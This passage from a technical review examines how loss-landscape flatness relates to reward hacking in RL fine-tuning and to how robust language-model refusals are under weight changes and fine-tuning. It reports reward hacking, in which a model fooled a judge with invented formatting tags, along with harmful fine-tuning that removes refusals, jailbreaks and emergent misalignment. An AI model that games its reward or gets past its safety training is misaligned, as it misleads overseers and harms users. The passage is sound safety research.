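where γ sets the strength of the penalty. In their mathematics experiments γ and ε are both 0.001, so g₁ cancels and the update uses g₂ alone. That is SAM, except that the length of the perturbation varies with the gradient.

### From flat weights to accurate rewards

Their theoretical argument has three steps:

1. Penalising the gradient favours flat maxima in weight space. This follows earlier work on gradient penalties.
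2. At a flat maximum, the policy rarely produces sharp pairs, which are two similar actions with very different proxy rewards. This step builds on Lee and Yoon's proposition, but allows the return to fall slightly within the flat region.
3. If the true reward changes only gradually between similar actions, the proxy must be wrong about every sharp pair.

The third step can be made exact. The Bradley–Terry model, which most reward models use, says that people prefer the first of two responses with probability σ(R₁ − R₂), where R₁ and R₂ are their rewards and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The Bradley–Terry loss is the cross-entropy of the predicted preferences. Suppose the true reward changes by at most L per unit of distance, and call two actions a sharp pair if they lie within a distance d but their proxy rewards differ by more than K. If K is greater than Ld, the proxy's loss exceeds the lowest achievable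 loss by at least

2(σ(K) − σ(Ld))² × P,

where P is the probability that two actions drawn from the policy form a sharp pair. With K = 2 and Ld = 0.1, people would be almost indifferent between the two, with a preference of at most 52.5%, while the proxy predicts at least 88%. If a tenth of all pairs are like this, the excess loss is at least 0.025.

The second step is weaker. It assumes a policy that adds normal noise of fixed size to a mean action, and a proxy reward whose slope changes smoothly. It also assumes that, for any small change in the mean action, some weight change produces it. This last assumption rules out the earlier two-motor policy whose second action did not depend on its weight. But the radius of robustness should then depend on the smallest factor by which the network stretches weight changes, and the theorem still uses the largest.

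For a single prompt, these assumptions make flatness almost redundant. If the weights can produce any small change in the mean action and are at an exact maximum, the average proxy reward has zero slope at the mean action, however sharp the maximum is. The limit on sharp pairs then comes from the smoothness assumption and the size of the noise. Flatness might matter more when many prompts share the same weights, because only the average of their slopes must then be zero, but the proof considers one prompt at a time.

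The three steps also do not add up to a guarantee, because having fewer sharp pairs lowers the minimum possible error of the proxy, but the actual error can stay high. A reward model that adds 0.01 points for every extra word has no sharp pairs of this kind, yet it would teach a policy to pad its answers. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They do not show that their method avoids flat but incorrect maxima. They warn that if the proxy has such maxima, the method could even cause reward hacking, while the low gradient would falsely reassure anyone monitoring the training. They did not see this happen in their experiments.

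The assumptions also fit language models poorly. Text is discrete, and there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two responses. In mathematics, changing one digit can turn a correct answer into a wrong one, so the true reward does not change gradually unless the distance reflects meaning instead of spelling.

### Less reward hacking in practice

The experiments support the method better than the theory does. Ackermann and colleagues first trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using a large reward model in place of the true reward so that they could measure the proxy's accuracy. They used GRPO, which samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They added a KL penalty and regularly reset its reference to the current policy. After each reset, the gradient norm jumped and then fell, and the sharpness of the proxy return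 and the proxy's Bradley–Terry loss fell with it. For a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, resets raised the share of summaries that beat a reference summary from 62.2% to 78.1%. They made no difference on the largest Qwen model tested, where the share was 82.5% without resets and 82.0% with them.

Next they tested the explicit gradient penalty on Qwen 2.5 models. For AlpacaFarm, which contains general instructions, the table gives the share of responses that GPT-4.1 Nano preferred to a reference response. For GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, it gives the share of correct answers. In some runs a program checked the answers during training, and in others a small language model with access to the right answer judged them.

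| Task and proxy reward | Model size (billions of weights) | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 0.5 | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 1.5 | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 3 | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K, program | 0.5 | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
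| GSM8K, program | 1.5 | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| GSM8K, judge model | 0.5 | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K, judge model | 1.5 | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Reward hacking was clearest with the judge model. Without a penalty, the judge's scores rose steeply while real accuracy peaked early and then fell. The smaller model had learned to raise its scores by adding extra brackets and invented formatting tags. The gradient's length began to grow as the hacking began. With the gradient penalty, training with a judge of 1.5 billion weights worked as well as training without the penalty and with a judge of 4 billion weights.

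The gains when the program checked answers are harder to attribute to less reward hacking. The reward there combined correctness and formatting, and without a penalty the small model focused more on formatting. On MATH, a harder set of problems, accuracy on the most difficult problems fell from 15.2% after 250 steps to 14.3% after 1,000 without a penalty, and rose from 15.4% to 16.2% with one. The focus on easy questions looks more like ordinary forgetting, since the easy answers are correct, although Ackermann and colleagues regard it as a kind of reward hacking.

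The comparison between the gradient penalty and the KL penalty is not entirely fair. Neither penalty's strength was tuned on the mathematics tasks. When a program checked the answers, the KL penalty did worse than no penalty on the smaller model, so it may have been too strong there. The gradient penalty was also used with a higher learning rate, which suited it better. These differences are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 1.9% and 67.8%, but they could explain some of the smaller gaps.

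### Steep rewards in image generation

Kim and Sim, in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, found something similar in image generators. A diffusion model turns random noise into an image over many small steps. Engineers can fine-tune it by scoring each finished image with a reward model and following the gradient of that score back through the image to the generator's weights. Kim and Sim compare reward hacking to an adversarial attack because the generator may learn small changes that raise the score without improving the image.

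They measured sharpness over images, as the drop in a reward model's score when each image moves a small distance ρ in the direction that lowers the score fastest. For small ρ this is ρ times the slope, so it measures steepness rather than curvature. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 to raise its score from one reward model, HPSv2, and used two others as proxies for human preference. During training, the sharpness of HPSv2 correlated at −0.80 and −0.67 with the scores from the other two. Anything that changed steadily over the run would also correlate with those scores, so this is weak evidence that sharpness itself lowers them.

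Their remedy perturbs both the image and the generator's weights in the direction that lowers the reward, then trains on the result. They added it to four fine-tuning methods, including AlignProp, which used HPSv2 as its training reward. AlignProp alone had raised the HPSv2 score on a standard set of prompts from 23.57 to 24.93 but lowered the score from PickScore, another reward model, from 20.55 to 20.21, which suggests mild reward hacking. With the perturbations, the scores rose to 32.02 and 21.53. The large rise in the HPSv2 score suggests that the perturbations made training more effective in general as well as less prone to hacking.

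Kim and Sim report that each perturbation helps by itself and that using both works best. In a study, 17 people preferred the new images in 57% to 68% of comparisons, depending on the model and the question, but Kim and Sim consider the study too small to be conclusive.

### Is reward hacking fragile in weight space?

If policies that exploit flaws in the reward sit on narrower peaks than policies that do the intended task, then methods that seek flat maxima should avoid the exploiting policies, and small random weight changes should disrupt the exploits before they disrupt useful skills. There is little evidence for this. Steepness over images or actions differs from sharpness over weights, and the gradient norm can be a misleading measure of sharpness.

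Suppose a model chooses between an honest answer, which earns a proxy reward of 0, and a trick that fools the judge, which earns 1. A single weight θ sets the probability of the trick, p = σ(θ), so the expected proxy reward is also p, and its gradient with respect to θ is p(1 − p). The gradient is 0.01 when the model uses the trick 1% of the time, 0.25 at 50%, and 0.01 again at 99%. It grows as the model starts using the trick, as Ackermann and colleagues observed, but a model that has fully adopted the trick is at a very flat point. At 99%, lowering θ by 0.5 reduces p only to 98.4%.

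All these numbers would be the same if the honest answer earned the reward instead, so a growing gradient is a sign that behaviour is changing rapidly, for better or worse. In the summarisation runs, the gradient also jumped at the start of each cycle, when the proxy reward was rising quickly and the model was improving. A gradient penalty may still help, because it slows the adoption of a trick while the trick is rare, but it would slow the adoption of good habits in the same way.

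*Flat-RLVR* provides some evidence against the concern, raised by this example, that seeking flatness makes a policy repeat whatever it already does. It applies SAM to every fifth or tenth step of GRPO on mathematics problems with checkable answers, and tests whether the model still produces a variety of correct solutions. Ordinary GRPO tends to concentrate on solutions the model already produces often, so the model answers more problems at the first attempt but may solve fewer when allowed hundreds of attempts.

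With a Qwen model of 1.5 billion weights, SAM left average first-attempt accuracy on five test sets about the same (15.2%, against 15.6% for GRPO) and raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts from 64.8% to 67.3%. The confidence intervals overlap, but the direction was the same for two variants of GRPO and for a Llama model. Averaged across test sets, 6.3% of problems were solvable by the original model but not after ordinary GRPO training, and 5.4% were solvable only after training. With SAM, these shares were 2.8% and 6.3%. SAM also made the policy flatter, reducing the average rise in loss under random weight noise from 0.443 to 0.060.

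The theory in *Flat-RLVR* does not explain these results, because it assumes that the helpful part of SAM's correction outweighs everything the analysis leaves out, and its conclusion follows almost immediately from that assumption. On programming problems, the version with SAM solved 54.5% at the first attempt and 89.6% within 256 attempts, which put it between the original model (42.3% and 91.5%) and GRPO (56.7% and 85.6%) on both measures. Shorter training might have had the same effect, but it would not explain the mathematics results, where the version with SAM solved more problems than the original model.

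None of this work tests reward hacking directly, since the program in *Flat-RLVR* rewards answers that are actually correct. A direct test would compare hacked and honest policies with the same proxy reward, add noise to their weights, and record how quickly the hacking behavior and the real skill disappear. The noise would have to change both policies' action probabilities by the same amount, as in SHAPO, because otherwise differences in the scale of the weights could determine the result. Ackermann and colleagues came closest by tracking sharpness and proxy accuracy together, but only within a single training run, where both also depend on how recently the reference policy was reset.

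## Safety behaviour of language models when their weights are moved

Researchers have tested how well refusals survive changes to a model's weights. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and other people often fine-tune those models for their own purposes. Fine-tuning moves the weights but doesn't change the loss landscape, so flatness should be most likely to predict behaviour in this setting.

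### How a safety landscape is drawn

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, replaced the training loss with a direct measure of behaviour. Let S(w) be the percentage of harmful requests that a model with weights w answers. They choose a direction d in weight space and plot

f(α) = S(w + αd)

as α moves away from zero. For a random direction, the procedure is as follows:

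1. Draw a random number for each weight.
2. Rescale these numbers layer by layer, so that the part of d in each layer is as long as the layer's own weights. At α = 0.1, every layer then moves by 10% of its length.
3. At each of 20 steps along the line, give the altered model 80 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set.
4. Count a request as answered if the response contains no phrase from a list of typical refusals.

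The rescaling makes models comparable when their weights differ in magnitude, much as adaptive sharpness does. To compare two versions of a model, such as before and after fine-tuning, d can instead be the difference between their weights.

The phrase list is a crude measure of safety. A LLaMA 2 model without safety training looked partly safe because it repeated the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, and this was counted as refusal. Gibberish could be wrongly counted as compliance, but Peng and colleagues report that the altered models still wrote fluently where S was high.

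### The safety basin and its score

Peng and colleagues tested four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights each: LLaMA 2, LLaMA 3, Mistral (version 0.2) and Vicuna (version 1.5). In all four, S stayed near its original level for small α, then rose almost vertically. They call this flat region the safety basin. Scores on exam questions in mathematics, history and policy instead peaked at the original weights and declined gradually on both sides.

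Peng and colleagues summarise a basin in one number, the VISAGE score. It is the average of 100 − S over values of α drawn evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, averaged again over three random directions. A higher score means a safer neighbourhood. The formula also requires S < 100, which seems to exclude the points where the model answers every request. For example, if S is 0 for α between −0.2 and 0.2 and 100 everywhere else, the average over all points is 40, but the average over the points that meet the condition is 100, however narrow the basin. They describe the score as an average depth and leave measures of width to future work.

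LLaMA 3 had the highest score, followed by LLaMA 2, Mistral and Vicuna. Two of the models were then fine-tuned on small sets of harmful examples to test whether the score predicts how well safety survives fine-tuning. The table shows the share of 520 harmful requests that each model answered.

| Model | VISAGE | Before | After 10 examples | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-chat | 85.3 | 0.2% | 85.2% | 90.2% | 95.4% |
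| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 73.3 | 2.5% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 96.7% |

Peng and colleagues conclude that VISAGE measures the risk of fine-tuning in advance. The evidence for this is thin. A score has an even chance of ranking two models correctly by luck, and the share of requests answered before fine-tuning ranks them the same way. The difference between the models is also small compared with the damage to both. (Another table in the paper gives Vicuna a score of 77.4, which does not change the order.)

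They also plotted the path of LLaMA 2's weights during fine-tuning. Harmful examples moved the weights further from the starting point with each pass, until they left the basin. When the training data also contained 100 safe examples, the weights stayed in the basin and the model kept refusing harmful requests.

### Flat in most directions, steep in the worst

*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found basins for other skills too. The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-weight Mistral model on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and refusals, adding noise of the same size to every weight. Performance on each skill stayed nearly constant until the weights had moved some distance, and then collapsed. In Llama and Qwen, the safety basin was about as large as the one for general knowledge, but in Mistral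 it was much smaller.

This disagrees with Peng and colleagues, who regard the basin shape as unique to safety. The scoring method may explain part of the difference. Chen and colleagues saw basins when they marked each generated answer right or wrong, but a smooth landscape when they used the probabilities of the answers. A probability can fall a long way before the answer changes, so marking answers right or wrong would produce a flat floor with a sharp edge. Chen and colleagues argue that scoring is not the whole explanation, because models inside the basin often reworded their solutions and still reached the right answer.

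Both groups found wider basins in larger models. The smallest Qwen model, with half a billion weights, had a smooth landscape with no clear basin. Current frontier models may therefore have wider basins than any model in these experiments.

Chen and colleagues also measured how common the safe directions are. For Qwen2.5-7B, they found with 99% confidence that noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 leaves refusals intact in more than 90% of random directions. When they searched for the worst direction, using moves of the same length, every model's score on every skill had already collapsed at the smallest step they plotted.

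Fine-tuning fell between these extremes. The landscape from Qwen2.5-7B towards its developer's long-context version looked like the one for random directions. It was narrower and steeper towards a version fine-tuned on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions. Refusals collapsed quickly towards a version fine-tuned on harmful examples, but the other skills survived, so this direction differs from the worst one, which destroys both.

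Can a wide basin guarantee anything about fine-tuning in an arbitrary direction? Chen and colleagues prove that it can, by a standard argument about averages over noise. If a model responds safely to a share p of requests under weight noise of standard deviation σ, and fine-tuning moves the weights a distance D, then the fine-tuned model responds safely under the same noise to at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ)

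of them, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

The guarantee covers changes to the weights in every direction, but only over a tiny distance, D. For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues use σ = 0.003 and p = 0.9, and the guaranteed share falls to one half at D = 0.0038. Random noise with σ = 0.003 in each of the 7 billion weights moves the model a distance of about 250, roughly 65,000 times as far. If fine-tuning changed every weight by only 0.000001, D would be 0.08 and the guarantee would be worthless. Chen and colleagues describe the bound as loose.

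Their practical test used a GPT-2 model with 127 million weights. Adding noise to the weights during pre-training widened the model's basins, and the model later lost less of its general ability during fine-tuning than models trained with Adam, SAM or dropout. This supports the idea that flatness protects existing skills, but the model had no safety training, so the experiment did not test refusals.

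### Why random directions miss the danger

A random direction in a space of billions of dimensions has almost no component along any particular few of them. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, calculate what this means for safety. They measure damage by the fall in the average log-probability of the safe responses. Near the original weights, this is approximately ½δᵀFδ for a weight change δ, where F is the Fisher information computed on those responses. For a random move of length η in n dimensions, the expected damage is

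η² tr(F) / (2n).

Suppose a model has 7 billion weights, and the curvature is 1,000 in ten directions and zero in all others. A random move of length 1 causes expected damage of about 0.0000007, while a move of the same length along one of the ten directions causes damage of 500. Fine-tuning can be harmful even if only a small part of its move lies along one of these directions. If that part is 1% of the move's length, the damage is 0.05, about 70,000 times the expected damage from a random move.

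Testing more random directions won't solve the problem, because almost all of them will miss the ten steep ones. Chen and colleagues found that over 90% of directions are safe, but this is consistent with fine-tuning always moving the weights in one of the unsafe directions. Peng and colleagues had the same difficulty plotting the path of fine-tuning, which was nearly perpendicular to any random direction, so they used the line between the original and the fine-tuned weights instead.

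Springer and colleagues argue that training on harmless data can move the weights in a dangerous direction even if it starts perpendicular to all such directions, because the curvature of the new task's loss can bend its path towards them. In a small example, one weight, x, matters for the new task and another, y, matters for safety. The fine-tuning loss is −x − cxy, and the damage to safety is λy²/2. At x = y = 0, the fine-tuning loss has no slope in y, so descent starts by increasing only x. As x grows, the slope in y becomes −cx, so y grows too. After a short time t, x is about t, y is about ct²/2, and the damage is about λc²t⁴/8. Doubling this short training time therefore makes the damage about 16 times as large.

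They prove a general version of this fourth-power law for cases where safety depends on a few steep directions, the first updates avoid those directions, and the new task's curvature pushes the weights towards them. They call the resulting loss of safety structurally inevitable, but that is true only under these conditions. The main analysis also assumes that the original model's safe behaviour was exactly optimal, though they say weaker assumptions are enough.

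### Flatter after safety training, but still fragile

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured the same kind of Fisher information in a real model and found that it was concentrated, as it must be for the argument to hold. Before safety training, the 64 largest eigenvalues in each part of the network made up 49% of the total for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions. Safety training lowered the largest eigenvalue about a hundredfold in most layers, so refusals became much flatter by this measure.

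Across the model families tested, aligned models that had refused almost all harmful requests answered up to 85.7% of them after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. Their accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. Examples whose gradients conflicted with safety did about as much damage as random examples or examples with little conflict.

The flattening probably occurs because the model becomes more confident in its refusals. The Fisher information here averages the squared gradients of the log-probability of a refusal, and these gradients vanish as that probability approaches 1. Successful safety training would therefore lower this measure of sharpness whether or not the refusals had become harder to undo, as confidence lowers sharpness in classifiers.

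After the harmless fine-tuning, sharpness in the last layer rose 11.2-fold for refusals and 1.2-fold for science questions. Guo and colleagues argue that this renewed sharpness makes refusals fragile. It may equally be a result of that fragility, since a model that has become less likely to refuse has larger gradients for refusals. In their other experiments, which give better evidence of where the failure occurs, signs of refusal remained inside the fine-tuned model but no longer dominated its output, and a few safety examples were enough to restore refusals.

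They also tried to prevent the collapse by limiting sharpness with adaptive SAM and LoRA, a common method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Both reduced the early damage, but the protection weakened as the fine-tuning data grew.

### A basin that is wide in one direction

If safety depends on the direction in which the weights move, a training method could favour safe directions. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, define an alignment direction as the weights of a safety-trained model minus those of its base model. Llama-2-7B stayed safe over a long distance along this direction but only a short distance along the direction of harmful fine-tuning. They call this shape a narrow safety basin. Their method, also called AsFT, penalises the squared length of the component of the weight change perpendicular to the alignment direction.

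Yang and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning moved the weights almost exactly perpendicular to the alignment direction, with an average cosine of 0.0006, and they explain its danger by this. But being perpendicular can't be what makes a direction dangerous, because nearly every direction in such a large space is almost perpendicular to any given one. This includes random directions, and Peng and colleagues found that models tolerate those well.

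AsFT may work simply because its penalty keeps the model close to its starting point in almost every direction, which would limit the damage from harmful changes even if the alignment direction had no special role. The cosine between a harmful change and the alignment direction is 0.0006, so more than 99.9999% of the change's squared length is penalised.

In tests by Yang and colleagues, AsFT limited the damage that fine-tuning did to safety. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on five mixtures of 1,000 examples, with between 0% and 20% of the examples harmful. On average, ordinary fine-tuning gave unsafe outputs for 21.5% of unseen malicious instructions, and AsFT for 4.1%. Accuracy on the intended task was about the same, at 83.3% and 83.8% respectively. Safe LoRA, which projects the finished changes onto a subspace derived from the alignment direction, gave 6.8% unsafe outputs and 81.0% accuracy.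 It was slightly safer than AsFT on two of the mixtures but much less safe on the mixture with the most harmful examples, with 20% unsafe outputs against 6%.

A control that penalised movement equally in all directions would show whether the alignment direction matters. The closest baseline, Lisa, also limits drift, and its better version gave 14.5% unsafe outputs. But Lisa differs in other ways too, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the direction.

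### Restoring refusals after fine-tuning

Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, repair a model after the damage is done. Let H be the Hessian of the loss on useful examples that the model should still handle well, and g the gradient of the loss on harmful ones. Their update moves the weights along

H⁻¹g.

The update raises the loss on harmful text, and the inverse Hessian H⁻¹ makes it larger in directions where the loss on useful text is flat, because changes there will do little harm to other skills. If the gradient g is equal in two directions and H is 100 in one and 1 in the other, the update moves the weights 100 times as far in the second. To keep the calculation manageable, the method estimates H⁻¹ from a few gradient differences and changes only the LoRA matrices.

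The table gives the share of 382 AdvBench requests that each model answered harmfully. SaLoRA, a rival method, protects safety features during fine-tuning.

| Model | Original | After ordinary LoRA | SaLoRA | Curvature-aware repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 25.5% | 8.1% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% | 24.7% | 3.4% | 1.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0% | 21.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On Qwen, the repair also raised the VISAGE score from 21.1 to 56.1, compared with 32.1 for SaLoRA. Part of such a gain follows from the score's definition, because a model that answers fewer harmful requests before its weights are moved starts with a larger safety margin.

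Bach and colleagues justify the method by arguing that fine-tuning leaves the landscape for harmful content almost unchanged. They compared curvature patterns in Llama-3-8B before and after fine-tuning, and these differed by 1.5% for harmful content and 20.4% for general instructions. They infer that the safety mechanisms remain in place. But on the closely related Llama-3.1, harmful answers rose from 1.4% to 25.5% after fine-tuning. If the landscape can stay so similar while behaviour changes this much, its similarity is a poor indicator of safety. The method may still work for the reason they give, which would fit Guo and colleagues' finding that traces of refusal survive.

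### Choosing which examples to train on

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, tried to prevent the damage by leaving out some of the training data. For each harmless example, they measured the length of the gradient it produces in the original model. Long gradients often come from tasks with very short answers, which differ most from the model's usual style. The researchers fine-tuned two models on 3,000 of the 15,000 examples in Dolly, a public set of instructions, and chose the 3,000 in three different ways.

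| Examples used | Qwen2.5-7B: VISAGE | Qwen2.5-7B: harmful requests answered | Llama-3.1-8B: VISAGE | Llama-3.1-8B: harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 78.5 | 2.1% | 67.7 | 3.2% |
| Longest gradients | 48.8 | 18.4% | 48.9 | 15.1% |
| Random | 57.0 | 12.7% | 52.8 | 9.8% |
| Gradients of middling length | 65.5 | 5.8% | 59.3 | 4.9% |

Within each model, a lower VISAGE score always went with more harmful answers. This is partly because both measures test the same fine-tuned model on harmful requests.

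The original models' VISAGE scores give a better test of prediction, and Qwen's was about 11 points higher than Llama's. If a higher score meant less risk, Qwen should have answered fewer harmful requests after the same fine-tuning, but it answered more in all three cases. The comparison is imperfect because Bach and colleagues set the range of α separately for each model. In a longer experiment, where the models learned four tasks in turn from all the data, Llama answered more harmful requests than Qwen (44.2% against 36.7%), though both figures varied widely between stages. These results and those for the two models of 2024 don't establish that VISAGE predicts which model will stay safest after fine-tuning.

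The selection method still worked in the longer experiment. Training on examples with medium-length gradients lowered the average share of harmful requests answered to 10.2% for Qwen and 18.3% for Llama, with little or no loss of task accuracy. Training on examples with the shortest gradients was safer still, but the models learned the tasks slightly less well. Capping the length of each update reduced Qwen's share only from 36.7% to 31.2%, so the choice of examples seems to matter in addition to the size of the updates.

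### Stable but unsafe

A flat region keeps behaviour the same, whether the behaviour is good or bad. *HarmRLVR* (2025) plots the landscape of a model deliberately trained to be harmful and describes a plateau on which the model answers most harmful requests over the whole range of random weight changes. The original model had a deep safety basin. If a model answers 95% of harmful requests at every point, S does not rise when its weights move, so the model counts as perfectly flat. Its VISAGE score is 5, because VISAGE also takes the level of safety into account. A training method that seeks only flatness would not rule out such a model.

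Harmful behaviour isn't always stable. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, also behaves badly in unrelated conversations. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few examples of good behaviour at first seemed to erase this misalignment almost immediately. When the researchers changed surface features of the data but kept its meaning, models repeatedly became misaligned and recovered. They conclude that emergent misalignment is more brittle than earlier work implied and may partly reflect the data and the tests. These cycles came from further training, so they don't show how the misaligned models would respond to random weight changes.

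### Changed weights and unfamiliar prompts

None of these studies compares the width of the safety basin with resistance to unfamiliar prompts across a range of models. The two properties are separate, because a model can refuse plainly worded harmful requests after any small random change to its weights and still answer a cleverly worded one when its weights are unchanged.

Peng and colleagues show that the basin depends on the system prompt. When they removed the default system prompt from Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.1, its VISAGE score fell from 74.1 to 20.8. With LLaMA 2's system prompt, which mentions safety explicitly, the score rose to 85.7. The weights were the same each time, so a basin that is wide with one system prompt may not be wide with another.

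Peng and colleagues also tried jailbreaks, prompts that other researchers had designed to get past refusals. Four of six worked on LLaMA 2, but some copies with slightly altered weights resisted much better, so the jailbreaks may have been fitted closely to the exact weights. Adding noise to the weights before each response might therefore be a defence, but Peng and colleagues point out that an attacker could design prompts that work on many altered copies. These results do not suggest that wide basins protect against jailbreaks, because LLaMA 2 had a high VISAGE score and most of the jailbreaks still worked on it.

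Chen and colleagues argue that, as with image classifiers, changing the input has the same effect as some change to the first layer's weights, so their bound also limits the harm from replacing one word with another. With the Qwen figures above, however, the bound guarantees that even half the responses stay safe only if the equivalent weight change is shorter than 0.0038. They say only a small fraction of replacements, such as swapping a word for the same word with a space in front, have negligible effects. They call the analysis heuristic, and it excludes attacks that change how the model divides text into pieces.

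The two studies led by Bach measured both basin width and resistance to attacks, but did not establish a link between them. In the 2025 study, curvature-aware repair widened the basin on Qwen. On Llama-3.1, it reduced the success rate of an attack that supplies the answer's opening words from 78.4% to 63.0%, compared with 47.4% for the original model. In the 2026 study, training Llama-3.1 on examples with middling gradients gave a higher VISAGE score after one task than training on random examples. After four tasks, the attack success rate on HarmBench, which includes both jailbreaks and plain requests, was 5.0%, compared with 27.8% after ordinary training. The wider basin and the greater resistance could both result from changing the model's behaviour less during fine-tuning, without the first causing the second.
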